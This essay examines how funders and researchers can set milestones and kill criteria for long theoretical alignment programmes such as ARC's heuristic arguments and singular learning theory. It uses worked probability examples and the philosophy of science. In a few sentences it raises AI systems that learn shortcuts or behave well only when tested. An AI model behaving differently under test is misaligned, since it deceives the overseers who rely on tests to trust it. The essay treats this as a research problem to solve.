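# Kill criteria and milestones for long-horizon foundational alignment research

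## What the long theoretical bets are and why progress on them is hard to judge

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Most alignment work deals with systems that companies sell today. A smaller part, foundational alignment research, seeks a theory or method that would work for much stronger systems, and it may take years to learn whether it has found one. Funders and researchers treat these programmes as bets because each will probably fail, but success would be worth a great deal. They use milestones and kill criteria, fixed in advance, to judge early whether a bet is going well enough to continue.

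### Why some researchers want a theory first

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs score well on example data. Developers then align the network mostly through more training of the same sort, using examples of good answers or people's ratings of answers. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that this procedure can produce two networks that do equally well on the training data but reach their answers in different ways, and so behave differently when they meet something new. One might work as its makers intended while the other has learned a shortcut or behaves well only under test, and a test that both pass cannot show which is which.

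Developers can release a weak system, watch what goes wrong and correct it, but they may not get that chance with a system strong enough to do serious harm. This is the main argument for having a theory ready beforehand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, accepts that practitioners may adapt in time, but expects that adopting scalable methods well in advance would lower the risk. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says more bluntly that without a predictive theory of training, developers are building by trial and error and hoping for the best.

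Jesse Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) compares the situation to the age of steam. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, the theory that explained what happens inside such engines, came decades later. The comparison supports the case for theory less than Hoogland suggests, because the first remedies needed no theory of heat, and a society could wait for one when each accident killed about ten people. The case for foundational work also depends on the claim that the first large failure of an AI system may do more harm than that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue against two objections: that empirical methods may continue to be enough, and that understanding networks this deeply may be impossible. But they concede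 that the degree of understanding safety requires may be out of reach.

### Heuristic arguments and singular learning theory

The usual way to learn how often a network does something is to run it on many inputs and count. This misses events too rare to appear in the sample, and an AI system's worst behaviours might be that rare. ARC wants to deduce the frequency from the network's weights and structure instead. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as a combination of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should). ARC's arguments are "heuristic" because they fall short of proof. They may assume, for example, that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a reason why they are not. *Competing with sampling* (2025), also from ARC,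 gives an example of the possible gain. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, then counting catastrophes takes about a billion billion runs, while estimating each condition separately takes about three million. ARC now uses the term "mechanistic estimates", and since 2025 its measurable test for them has been whether they match the accuracy of random sampling for the same computing effort.

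Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over some twenty years. Much of classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters always changes what the model does, but this is not true of neural networks. As the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast episode from May 2024, one can always move the weights in some direction without altering the network's behaviour. Some solutions have much more of this slack than others, and in SLT more slack means a simpler solution. The theory predicts that a learner with little data may settle on a simple solution that is slightly wrong, then jump to a more complicated and more accurate one as data accumulates. The worry for alignment is that the simple solution might be a shortcut that only resembles what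 the developers wanted. The research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators estimate the slack in real networks with a quantity called the local learning coefficient (LLC). They hope eventually to identify which patterns in the training data networks learn most deeply.

### From a theorem to a safer system

Either programme needs more than a correct theory to make AI systems safer. The theory has to be true of real networks and yield a method that a computer can carry out. That method has to work on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, and add a small enough burden that developers will adopt it. All of this has to happen before the systems that need it are in use.

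Even showing that the theory is true of real networks is harder than it looks, because Watanabe's theorems concern an idealised learner that judges every possible setting of its weights against the evidence. Companies instead train a network by adjusting one set of weights slightly after each batch of examples. Hoogland acknowledges that this leaves a gap, which researchers have to bridge by experiment. In 2024 Murfet cited language models of about three million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, that seemed to develop in stages as the theory suggests. He said it was still unclear whether the prediction matters for very large models.

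ARC's plan shows how much work can remain between a working piece of mathematics and a usable method. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by a researcher there, lists what the plan needs: estimators for many kinds of network, tools that spot structure as training creates it, a way of handling real-world inputs, and a definition of the behaviour to reward. A way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons would be an optional addition. ARC has made the most progress on the estimators. On structure, it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and it has spent very little time on real-world inputs. It will not be able to test techniques for specifying the behaviour to reward "for years". Once the method is ready, developers would still have to decide whether to use it.

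Simple arithmetic shows what such a chain does to the odds. Suppose that each of the five conditions (truth, computability, scale, adoption, timing) has a 60% chance, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. With 80% at each step the total is 33%, and even odds overall require about 87% at each step. A researcher can thus be sensibly optimistic about every part of a plan and still expect the whole to fail. Moreover, success at the start changes little. Establishing that the theory is true lifts the total from 8% to 13%, whereas establishing that it is false brings the total to zero.

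This sort of calculation can make any project look hopeless if it is divided into enough steps. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A theory that turns out to be true and simple is probably also easier to compute with, so the later probabilities should rise once the earlier conditions hold. The chance of some benefit is also higher than 8%, because a method that never reaches frontier models might still be useful on small ones.

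### Why the usual feedback is weak

Researchers in most fields learn that they are wrong by trying things, but alignment researchers cannot safely try the thing that matters most. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment with AI capabilities research, where a team trains a model, scores it on a standard test, adjusts and repeats. The corresponding signal for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a misaligned action, and researchers cannot wait for that to happen. They rely instead on proxies, such as experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these prove. For a theory about systems that do not exist yet, even good proxies may be slow to appear. The payoff lag, the time from starting research to using its result in building AI systems, can easily outlast the grant that paid for the work.

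The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can check it. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up. The ordinary sciences have experiments and formal methods, and their experts have a fairly strong record of agreeing on what counts as progress. What he calls conceptual research has none of these checks when someone needs to judge it, so people think about it, argue and come to a view, and their record of doing this well is weak. A long theoretical bet does not fit neatly into any of these kinds. The programme will publish theorems along the way, and referees can check them, but whether they bring safer AI any nearer is a conceptual question that refereeing does not settle.

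A group can therefore spend years producing correct and well-regarded papers that all bear on the same link in the chain. In the example above, papers that raised confidence in the theory's truth from 60% to 95% would raise the total only from 8% to 12%. The papers may also not be independent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues warn that results that share assumptions and methods have correlated uncertainties, so ten such results can provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Surveys of the field are of limited help here. Arb Research tried to include early and obscure work in its 2025 review of technical AI safety, but acknowledges that the review mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about.

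Expert judgment is of limited help because there are few experts, and many of those who know a programme best work on it. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number of full-time researchers on that topic at between one and ten. When an outsider posted a long criticism under *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, someone from the research side replied that it was probably the best critique since the work on heuristic explanations began, which suggests how seldom outsiders learn the material well enough to object usefully. Murfet knew of nobody beyond Watanabe and his collaborators who had really studied the learning process at the centre of SLT. Asking a wider group of alignment researchers doesn't settle the question either, since, as Carlsmith notes, they disagree about which existing work is good.

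Insiders know the most, but they also have years of effort and a reputation at stake. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course because of what they have already put in. This doesn't imply bad faith. The ARC researcher quoted above volunteers that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure would be "a huge red flag". In the comments on David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that the group had much clearer answers to most of the questions there than in 2025. Both may well be right. But a funder can hardly check whether the answers have become clearer, and the first researcher gave no date by which continued failure would count as a red flag.

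### What to fix in advance, and what exactly to stop

A *milestone* is an intermediate result, stated in advance, whose success or failure changes the estimated chance that the bet will pay off. A good paper that leaves everyone's estimate unchanged is not a milestone. A *kill criterion* is an observation, specified in advance with a date, that would lead researchers to stop the work or change direction. ARC's published plans say the group expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out. That is reasonable, but it falls short of a kill criterion because it includes no specific observation or date, so an outsider could not tell in any given year whether the group had reached that point.

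A *gate* is a scheduled decision to continue, change or stop, based on evidence from the milestones. A *time-box* is a fixed period after which work on a question ends unless researchers have reached a stated result. A gate requires somebody to make a decision, whereas a time-box ends the work by default. Either can lead to a *false kill*, which means stopping a programme that would have succeeded.

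It also matters whether a team stops a project, a method or an agenda. A project is one piece of work, such as extending ARC's estimator from simple networks to transformers, the design behind current language models. A method is a technique that several projects may share, such as the layer-by-layer calculation behind ARC's estimator. An agenda is the whole line of research and the reason for pursuing it, which for ARC is the claim that mechanistic estimates can help make powerful AI safe. A failed project is only weak evidence against the agenda, so a team can drop projects often and with little loss. In 2025 ARC adopted the goal of competing with sampling, which it considers more concrete than its earlier goals, but kept the same agenda.

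The opposite danger is that nothing ever counts against the agenda, and ARC's position is open to this. Suppose an estimator goes wrong because it treated two related quantities as unrelated. The ARC researcher holds that there must then be some further argument that would correct the estimate. That may be true, but it means no single failure can refute the agenda. Only a long run of failures to find such arguments could do so, and someone has to decide beforehand how long that run must be.

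### Two ways of being wrong

Bowkis and colleagues draw on the history of science for examples of both errors. Fields have spent enormous effort on unproductive hypotheses and have rejected well-supported ideas. Their example of a dead idea is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 gave evidence against it, but physicists abandoned it only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In a field as small as alignment theory, a dead programme wastes more than grant money, because it occupies people who could be working on something else.

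The history of SLT gives a modest reason to be wary of stopping too soon. When Murfet first opened Watanabe's book, he thought the idea could not be true and put the book away. Later, the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether the theory had any use for alignment, and Murfet said it did not. By 2024, alignment motivated most of his research. A funder who had consulted him at either of those earlier moments would have received a well-informed judgment that he later reversed, though his change of mind does not show that the work will succeed.

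Funding a dead programme is a more visible error than stopping a viable one, because the wasted money appears in the accounts, while nobody sees the result that the stopped programme would have produced. Suppose a three-year programme costs 2 million dollars a year and has a 10% chance of being viable, with one gate after the first year (the "example bet"). Stopping at the gate saves 4 million dollars. A funder who stops every such programme there will be right nine times out of ten but will never get a result. A funder who never stops one will keep every viable programme but, nine times out of ten, will spend the last 4 million dollars on a dead one. Which funder does better depends on what a success would be worth. To do better than both, a funder needs the first year to produce evidence that can distinguish a viable programme from a dead one.

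## How to write an intermediate target that can fail

The first year can distinguish a viable programme from a failing one only if the two would probably produce different results by the end of it. Many research aims do not meet this condition. For example, a group working on singular learning theory might promise to "understand phase transitions better" (phase transitions are abrupt changes in how a network solves its task during training). Any competent group would understand them better after a year of work, whether or not the theory has a future, so a funder cannot judge the theory's prospects by whether the group kept its promise.

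### Turning a vague aim into a target

The group can first ask what understanding phase transitions would let someone do that other people could not. The most useful answer is probably to predict them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of how networks learn should make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check. Some theory already does this. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen describes how researchers studied infinitely wide networks to work out how the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) changes as a network grows.

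So the group now promises to forecast phase transitions from the LLC, its estimate of a network's effective complexity. This target is better, but it could still hardly fail, because forecasting one transition in one network would meet it. The group has to define "abrupt", for example as a jump of 30 percentage points in accuracy on some skill within 2% of the training run, and "forecast", for example as an alarm before the jump begins. It must also count false alarms, since a method that raised the alarm constantly would catch every jump.

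The score then needs a baseline, which is the result someone could get without the theory. The obvious baseline here is the loss curve, the running record of a network's errors that developers already keep. If the loss curve gives as much warning, nobody needs the LLC. The group also needs to make a fair effort on the baseline, because a mediocre method can look good next to a poorly executed alternative. (ARC's test has the advantage of a built-in baseline, random sampling.) Next the group sets a threshold, the margin by which its method has to beat the baseline, since a margin of one percentage point might be luck.

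The choice of cases matters as much as the threshold. Nguyen notes that conclusions about which algorithm performs best often change when researchers vary or widen the experimental settings. The group should therefore name a range of networks and tasks, including some it has never worked with.

An intermediate target needs a date, because without one a group that has not succeeded can always say that it has not finished. It also needs an outside judge, so that the group does not mark its own work. The judge should apply a written rule rather than give an opinion, because even experts' opinions are inconsistent. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

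Finally, the group and its funder write down the decision that follows from each outcome. If the funder would pay for a second year regardless, the target is only a progress report. With all seven parts in place (quantity, baseline, threshold, cases, date, judge and decisions), the aim might read like this:

> Within twelve months, the LLC method will forecast at least 60% of the abrupt jumps in 40 small language models that an outside researcher trains on tasks new to the group. It will forecast at least 20 percentage points more of them than a well-tuned forecaster that uses only the loss curve. Each method may raise false alarms in at most 10% of the runs without a jump. The outside researcher will keep the runs and compute the scores. If the method reaches the target, the group will move to models a hundred times larger. If it beats the baseline but misses the target, the group will spend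 three more months on the estimator and repeat the test once, on new runs. If it does not beat the baseline, the group will stop using the LLC for forecasting.

The figures are hypothetical, and a real group would need pilot runs to choose them. A failure would end the method but not the agenda, because the theory could correctly explain why transitions happen even if the LLC gives no early warning of them.

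### How much a result should move the estimate

In the example bet, the programme has a 10% chance of being viable. Suppose that a viable programme would reach the first-year milestone with probability 0.8 and a dead one with probability 0.3. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a programme is viable once it has reached the milestone:

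(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

If the programme misses the milestone, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.65 ≈ 0.03

Among 100 such programmes, 10 would be viable and 90 dead. Eight viable programmes and 27 dead ones would reach the milestone, while two viable ones and 63 dead ones would miss it. A funder who stopped every programme that missed would end 63 dead ones and wrongly end two viable ones, but would keep paying for 27 dead ones. A programme that passed would still be more likely to be dead than viable, since 27 of the 35 that passed would be dead.

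The estimate moves only because the two probabilities differ, and the ratio between them determines how far. Here is the same 10% bet with three different milestones:

| Milestone | Reached if viable | Reached if dead | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example bet | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| Very hard | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

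Reaching the easy milestone would barely change the funder's estimate. Missing it would halve the estimate, but fewer than one programme in ten misses it, so the funder will usually learn almost nothing from the year. Reaching the very hard milestone would be a strong reason to expand the work, but most viable programmes miss it too, so it makes a poor kill criterion. To decide when to stop, a funder wants a milestone that nearly every viable programme would reach and few unviable ones would.

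The estimates after success and failure, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must also average to the original estimate, which is 10% in the example bet. So nobody can expect a fair test to raise their estimate on average. If a team feels sure the year's results will strengthen its case, either its original estimate was too low or it has not set itself a test.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 are judgments, and the second is harder to make because it requires imagining how well an able team would do with a wrong idea. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos remarked in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) that brilliant scholars with rich backers might succeed in pushing any fantastic programme ahead. If a dead programme's real chance of reaching the milestone is 0.5 rather than 0.3, success raises the estimate only to 15%. One safeguard is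 to have a supporter of the programme supply the first figure and a sceptic the second, before work starts.

A second success of the same strength would take the estimate from 23% to 44%, provided that the two milestones test different things.

### Why a missed target rarely refutes a theory

A kill criterion resembles a rule that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed for science. According to Lakatos's summary in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), honest scientists specify precisely what would make them give up their position. The rule is hard to apply because a theory rarely yields a prediction on its own.

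The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point early in the twentieth century, using an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory, and some of his contemporaries thought it refuted the particle theory. Duhem disagreed, because the failed prediction had depended on several assumptions, including some about how water and air act on the particles, and the experiment could not show which one was wrong. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

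W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. For example, someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none when she goes there, may change her mind about the houses. She could instead change her mind about what brick looks like or which street she is on.

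A missed target leaves the same freedom. If the LLC method fails to forecast the jumps, the group can blame the LLC estimates, the gaps between the saved copies of the network, or the small size of the models, and any of these may really be the cause. When astronomers found Uranus straying from the path calculated from Newton's theory, they proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Someone comparing only the two proposals could not easily have told which was the excuse.

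A group can test the supporting assumptions first. If it has already checked its LLC estimates on networks whose true LLC it knows, it cannot so easily blame the estimator for a later miss. Any remaining doubts belong in the 20% chance that a viable programme misses the milestone. The example bet already allows for Duhem's problem in this way, so a miss lowers the estimate to 3%, not to zero.

### Progress, decline and the missing time limit

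Because single failures settle so little, Lakatos judged research programmes by their record over time. He described a programme as having a hard core of claims that its members do not give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they may change when something goes wrong. The ARC researcher's conviction that some further argument would always correct a bad estimate resembles a hard core. Lakatos did not object to that. He argued that every programme has results it cannot explain. Newton's theory, for example, could not properly account for the moon's motion when he published it.

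Lakatos looked at whether changes to the belt led to new predictions that came true, and called a programme progressive if they did. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict, decades ahead, when a comet would return, and it did. In a degenerating programme, members only explain their own failures, or facts that others discovered, after the event.

He also sorted bad repairs into three kinds, which can help a funder judge a group's account of why it missed a target. The first and worst kind predicts nothing new. An example is "The models were too small" from a group that will not say what size would be large enough. The second kind makes a new prediction that fails, as when the group says forecasts will work above 100 million parameters and they fail there too. The third kind can succeed but has no proper place in the programme's plan. For example, the group might finally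 reach its 60% target by feeding the LLC and a dozen other statistics into a general-purpose forecasting program, but the result would be weak evidence for singular learning theory.

In his essay in the collection that Lakatos and Musgrave edited, Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that such standards have practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But a critic can object to any limit by asking why, if people may wait at all, they should not wait a little longer. Lakatos had urged patience against those who would reject a theory at its first failure, and the same argument applied to any limit he might set. Feyerabend concluded that without a limit, the standards were only a "verbal ornament".

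Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as he does not deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He thought that people who stayed would mostly have to work in private, though, because journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse to fund them. He admitted that such decisions need common sense as well as rules, and wanted there to be some way to appeal them. Feyerabend's *Against Method* began as his half of a planned debate with Lakatos, but according to Motterlini (2013), Lakatos died in February 1974 without having written the other half.

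Feyerabend was right that, in practice, a foundation cannot refuse money to degenerating programmes without deciding when, and Lakatos gave it no date. But Lakatos's distinction suggests how a funder could set one. A funder can stop at month twelve because the record no longer justifies the next payment, given the other uses for the money, without claiming that the theory is false. The date is arbitrary, as deadlines generally are. The researchers may carry on without the grant, and if the scores stay public, the funder can resume support when the scores improve.

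### Targets for work that has no experiments yet

Some theoretical programmes have nothing to measure in their first years, so their milestones have to be mathematical: a proof of a special case, a counterexample, an impossibility proof, or a simplified model that the group can solve completely. These milestones can fail as clearly as an experiment, but it is harder to tell what the failure means.

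Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes it, follows the attempts to prove a conjecture that for any solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube fits the conjecture, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One can respond to a counterexample by proving Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, only for solids without holes. This gives a true but narrower theorem, and it excludes some solids for which the formula works. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled through it, so that two of its faces become rings, has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. A mathematician who keeps excluding awkward solids will eventually have a circular result, that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.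 A research group can narrow its own conjecture in this way without noticing, so it should list in advance the cases that the theorem has to cover. If the programme needs a result about trained networks, a proof about networks with random weights does not meet the milestone.

Lakatos also separated counterexamples by what they contradict. If a counterexample contradicts the conclusion but no stated step of the proof, the proof depends on an unstated assumption. If it contradicts a step but not the conclusion, the proof needs repair, though the claim may survive. If it contradicts both, the mathematician may have to narrow the claim. A kill criterion should give most weight to counterexamples that contradict the conclusion in one of the listed cases, since the others are a normal part of improving a proof.

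A group may solve a toy model with a method that fails on real networks, or fail on a toy model with a method that would have worked on them. Simon and colleagues count solvable cases among the evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging, and compare them to the hydrogen atom in physics. One example is the deep linear network, which lacks the non-linear steps of an ordinary network and is simple enough to analyse exactly. But Simon and colleagues also expect a theory suited to realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted ones. Before starting, a group should therefore say which feature of real networks its toy model keeps, and which harder model the same method should solve next. If the toy model leaves out what makes the real problem hard, solving it doesn't show that the programme is viable.

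Impossibility proofs can be poor kill criteria because they often concern the worst case. A proof that no efficient method can predict the behaviour of every possible network would matter little to a programme that only needs to deal with the networks training produces. A contradiction in a programme's foundations is not always fatal either. Niels Bohr's model of the atom rested on inconsistent assumptions, and Lakatos thought Bohr was right to persist with it. A group that wants an impossibility result to serve as a kill criterion should name the exact assumption it cannot do without, and set a fixed time for finding a weaker substitute if someone disproves that assumption.

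Theoretical work can also drift from its original problem. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised sub-problems, which raised further sub-problems, and Carnap's programme solved enough of them to look busy and successful. According to Lakatos, it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. In extreme cases, the only problems left to solve are ones the researchers created. A funder can guard against this by counting only solutions to problems listed at the start. This rule will sometimes be unfair because, as Lakatos acknowledged, a programme may solve a better problem than the one it began with.

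### How targets go wrong

Researchers usually write their own milestones, because nobody else knows the work well enough, and they have an incentive to choose ones they will reach. Often they have already done half the work when they promise the result. Viable and dead programmes then both reach the milestone nearly every time, as with the easy milestone in the table. A funder can check for this by asking the team and a sceptic separately how likely the team is to reach the milestone. If both say 95%, the team needs a different one.

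A sound milestone can also lose its value through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. Nguyen discusses how this and related faults affect benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. In one well-known case, image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to rely on the background. Researchers can exploit a test in a similar way without intending to cheat. For example, they might try fifty versions of the LLC method on the test networks and report only the best one.

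Suppose this kind of tuning raises a viable programme's chance of reaching the milestone from 0.8 to 0.9, and a dead programme's chance from 0.3 to 0.7. Success would then raise the estimated chance that a programme is viable from 10% to only 12.5%, instead of 23%. More teams would reach the milestone, but the funder would learn less from each success. This is why the target above leaves the test runs with an outside researcher, who uses them once.

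Redefinition after the fact is harder to prevent, because it often happens in good faith. Ten months in, the group may discover that its definition of "abrupt" was a poor one and adopt a better one that happens to include the jumps its method forecasts well. Small choices like this can decide the outcome. Nguyen cites the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that slight changes in the selection of tasks can substantially change how methods rank. If a group may adjust the definitions after seeing the results, nearly any programme can reach its milestone, so success is no longer evidence.

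Researchers sometimes learn that they were measuring the wrong thing, so they should be allowed to change a target. But the judge should first score the original target as written and publish the result, and the new definition should apply only to data that nobody has yet examined. Lakatos similarly allowed scientists to defend a losing programme but insisted that the scores of the rival sides stay public.

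### Whether a programme should start without a metric

In the early 2020s, some empirical machine learning researchers argued that work on AI safety should start from a metric. They said a metric makes a vague problem manageable and lets researchers notice small improvements and compare different methods, while human judgment is slower, more expensive and less consistent. They cited computer vision, which many researchers in the 1980s treated as a branch of applied mathematics. Much of what those researchers built was later replaced by deep learning, whose practitioners mostly tinkered and measured their results on shared image datasets. On this view, theorists who cannot say how they would measure progress are probably working on the wrong thing.

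An early metric can lead funders to select the wrong work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain in *Safetywashing* that it is unclear how AI safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can improve it by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. A funder who judged a foundational programme by that score would think it a failure compared with the company, even if the programme's theory were correct.

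Early verdicts can also be wrong when the judges are careful. Lakatos advised leniency towards young programmes, which might need decades to get going, but he did not always judge well himself. In 1974, with his encouragement, his colleague Peter Urbach argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating in comparison with its rival, which explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode something of an "own goal" for Lakatos's method. The method allows for such reversals, but a funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have stopped the programme that later took the lead.

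The history of computer vision shows that theory without good measurements can lose to tinkering guided by them, but it does not show that a metric chosen in 1980 would have led anyone to deep learning sooner. Nguyen observes that successes in AI research typically come from exploration rather than from confirming a prediction. A group that has to produce a number while it is still exploring will probably choose an easy one.

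A programme still has to set targets, because a target does not have to be a metric. It can be a proof due by a set date, which fails if the proof does not appear or if a counterexample turns up in a case the theorem had to cover. For the earliest work, the deliverable could even be a description of the target, including its baseline, cases and judge. If the researchers still cannot describe any result that would lower their own estimate after a year, the funder has a good reason not to pay for a second year.

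## How the heuristic-arguments programme set itself a measurable test

ARC set out the idea of heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. About three years later, in November 2025, ARC wrote that it had previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress, and adopted one: whether its estimates could match random sampling using the same amount of computation. Since then it has published results against that benchmark and opened part of the problem to a public contest.

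### From a habit of mathematicians to a benchmark

The presumption of independence means treating two facts as unrelated until someone finds a link between them. Mathematicians rely on it for questions they cannot settle by proof, such as how often primes come in pairs that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in (ln n)² numbers. Summing this rate over the numbers up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and other primes reduce the overall factor to about 1.32. The corrected estimate is about 8,250 pairs, and the true count is 8,169.

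In its 2022 paper, ARC asked whether this way of estimating could become a general method. For a neural network, ARC would start from a simple estimate that assumes independence and correct it for whatever structure the network contains. But it was hard to tell when an estimate was good. Unlike a proof, which is either valid or not, a heuristic estimate can always be made a little more accurate or computed with a little less work, so ARC could have refined its methods for years without learning whether any would be useful.

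Comparison with sampling settles how close and how cheap an estimate has to be. In ARC's example of the catastrophe with three independent one-in-a-million conditions, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Running the network therefore takes about 10¹⁸ samples, compared with 3 × 10⁶ for estimating the conditions separately. These are minimums, since a million samples would contain each condition only about once. Estimating each condition to within roughly 10% would take 3 × 10⁸ samples in total, while running the network would take 10²⁰ to produce a hundred catastrophes.

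The method saves computation only because the conditions are known to be independent, so its accuracy depends on how well it describes the network's structure. If every input that met the first condition also met the other two, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is a conjecture about how well such accounts can work in general. Take a network M with weights θ, and divide its input into a context c and a remainder x. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random x when c is given. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than the weights themselves (up to a constant factor), such that for any tolerance ε:

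1. G runs in at most a constant multiple of Time(M)/ε², where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling:
   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The time and error conditions require G to match the accuracy of random sampling in about the same time. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. With ε = 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 runs, which reduces the expected squared error to a ten-thousandth of the variance.

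ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose π suggests an average output of 0, and G tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and still assumes the rest average 0. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short reason for it, and G may not answer 1 until π supplies that reason. This restriction makes sense, though it may seem perverse, for an AI system that behaves well whenever it is tested, because the untested inputs are the ones that matter.

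ARC uses an example to explain why deduction should keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large must have a cause. Different parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, in which case π can identify the correlation. Or only the first 10 bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. Then π only has to specify which bits matter, and G can check all 1,024 cases. If G has time for just 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general, but expects to beat it comfortably on trained networks because they have a lot of structure.

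An early version of the principle had no context, so the explanation could simply be the correct numerical answer, which the estimator would read out. This would satisfy the time and error conditions without anyone having understood anything. Adding a context closes this loophole because the explanation has to be fixed first and then work for contexts drawn at random. A 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ possible questions. An explanation about as long as the network is too short to list all the answers, so it has to contain something from which G can work them out.

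The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm monitors the training process and produces the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining a network took exactly as long as training it, the cost of building an AI system would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

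The MSP gives ARC a quantity to measure, a baseline and a threshold. A long search without success can't refute the MSP, because it never proves that no estimator exists. Individual applications can fail, however, and ARC has been working through a series of them. By late 2025 it had algorithms for several problems that involve no training, such as finding the share of a sphere that lies on the right side of many random planes at once. ARC later described these algorithms as part of a fairly general method for averages of random products.

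### Wide random networks

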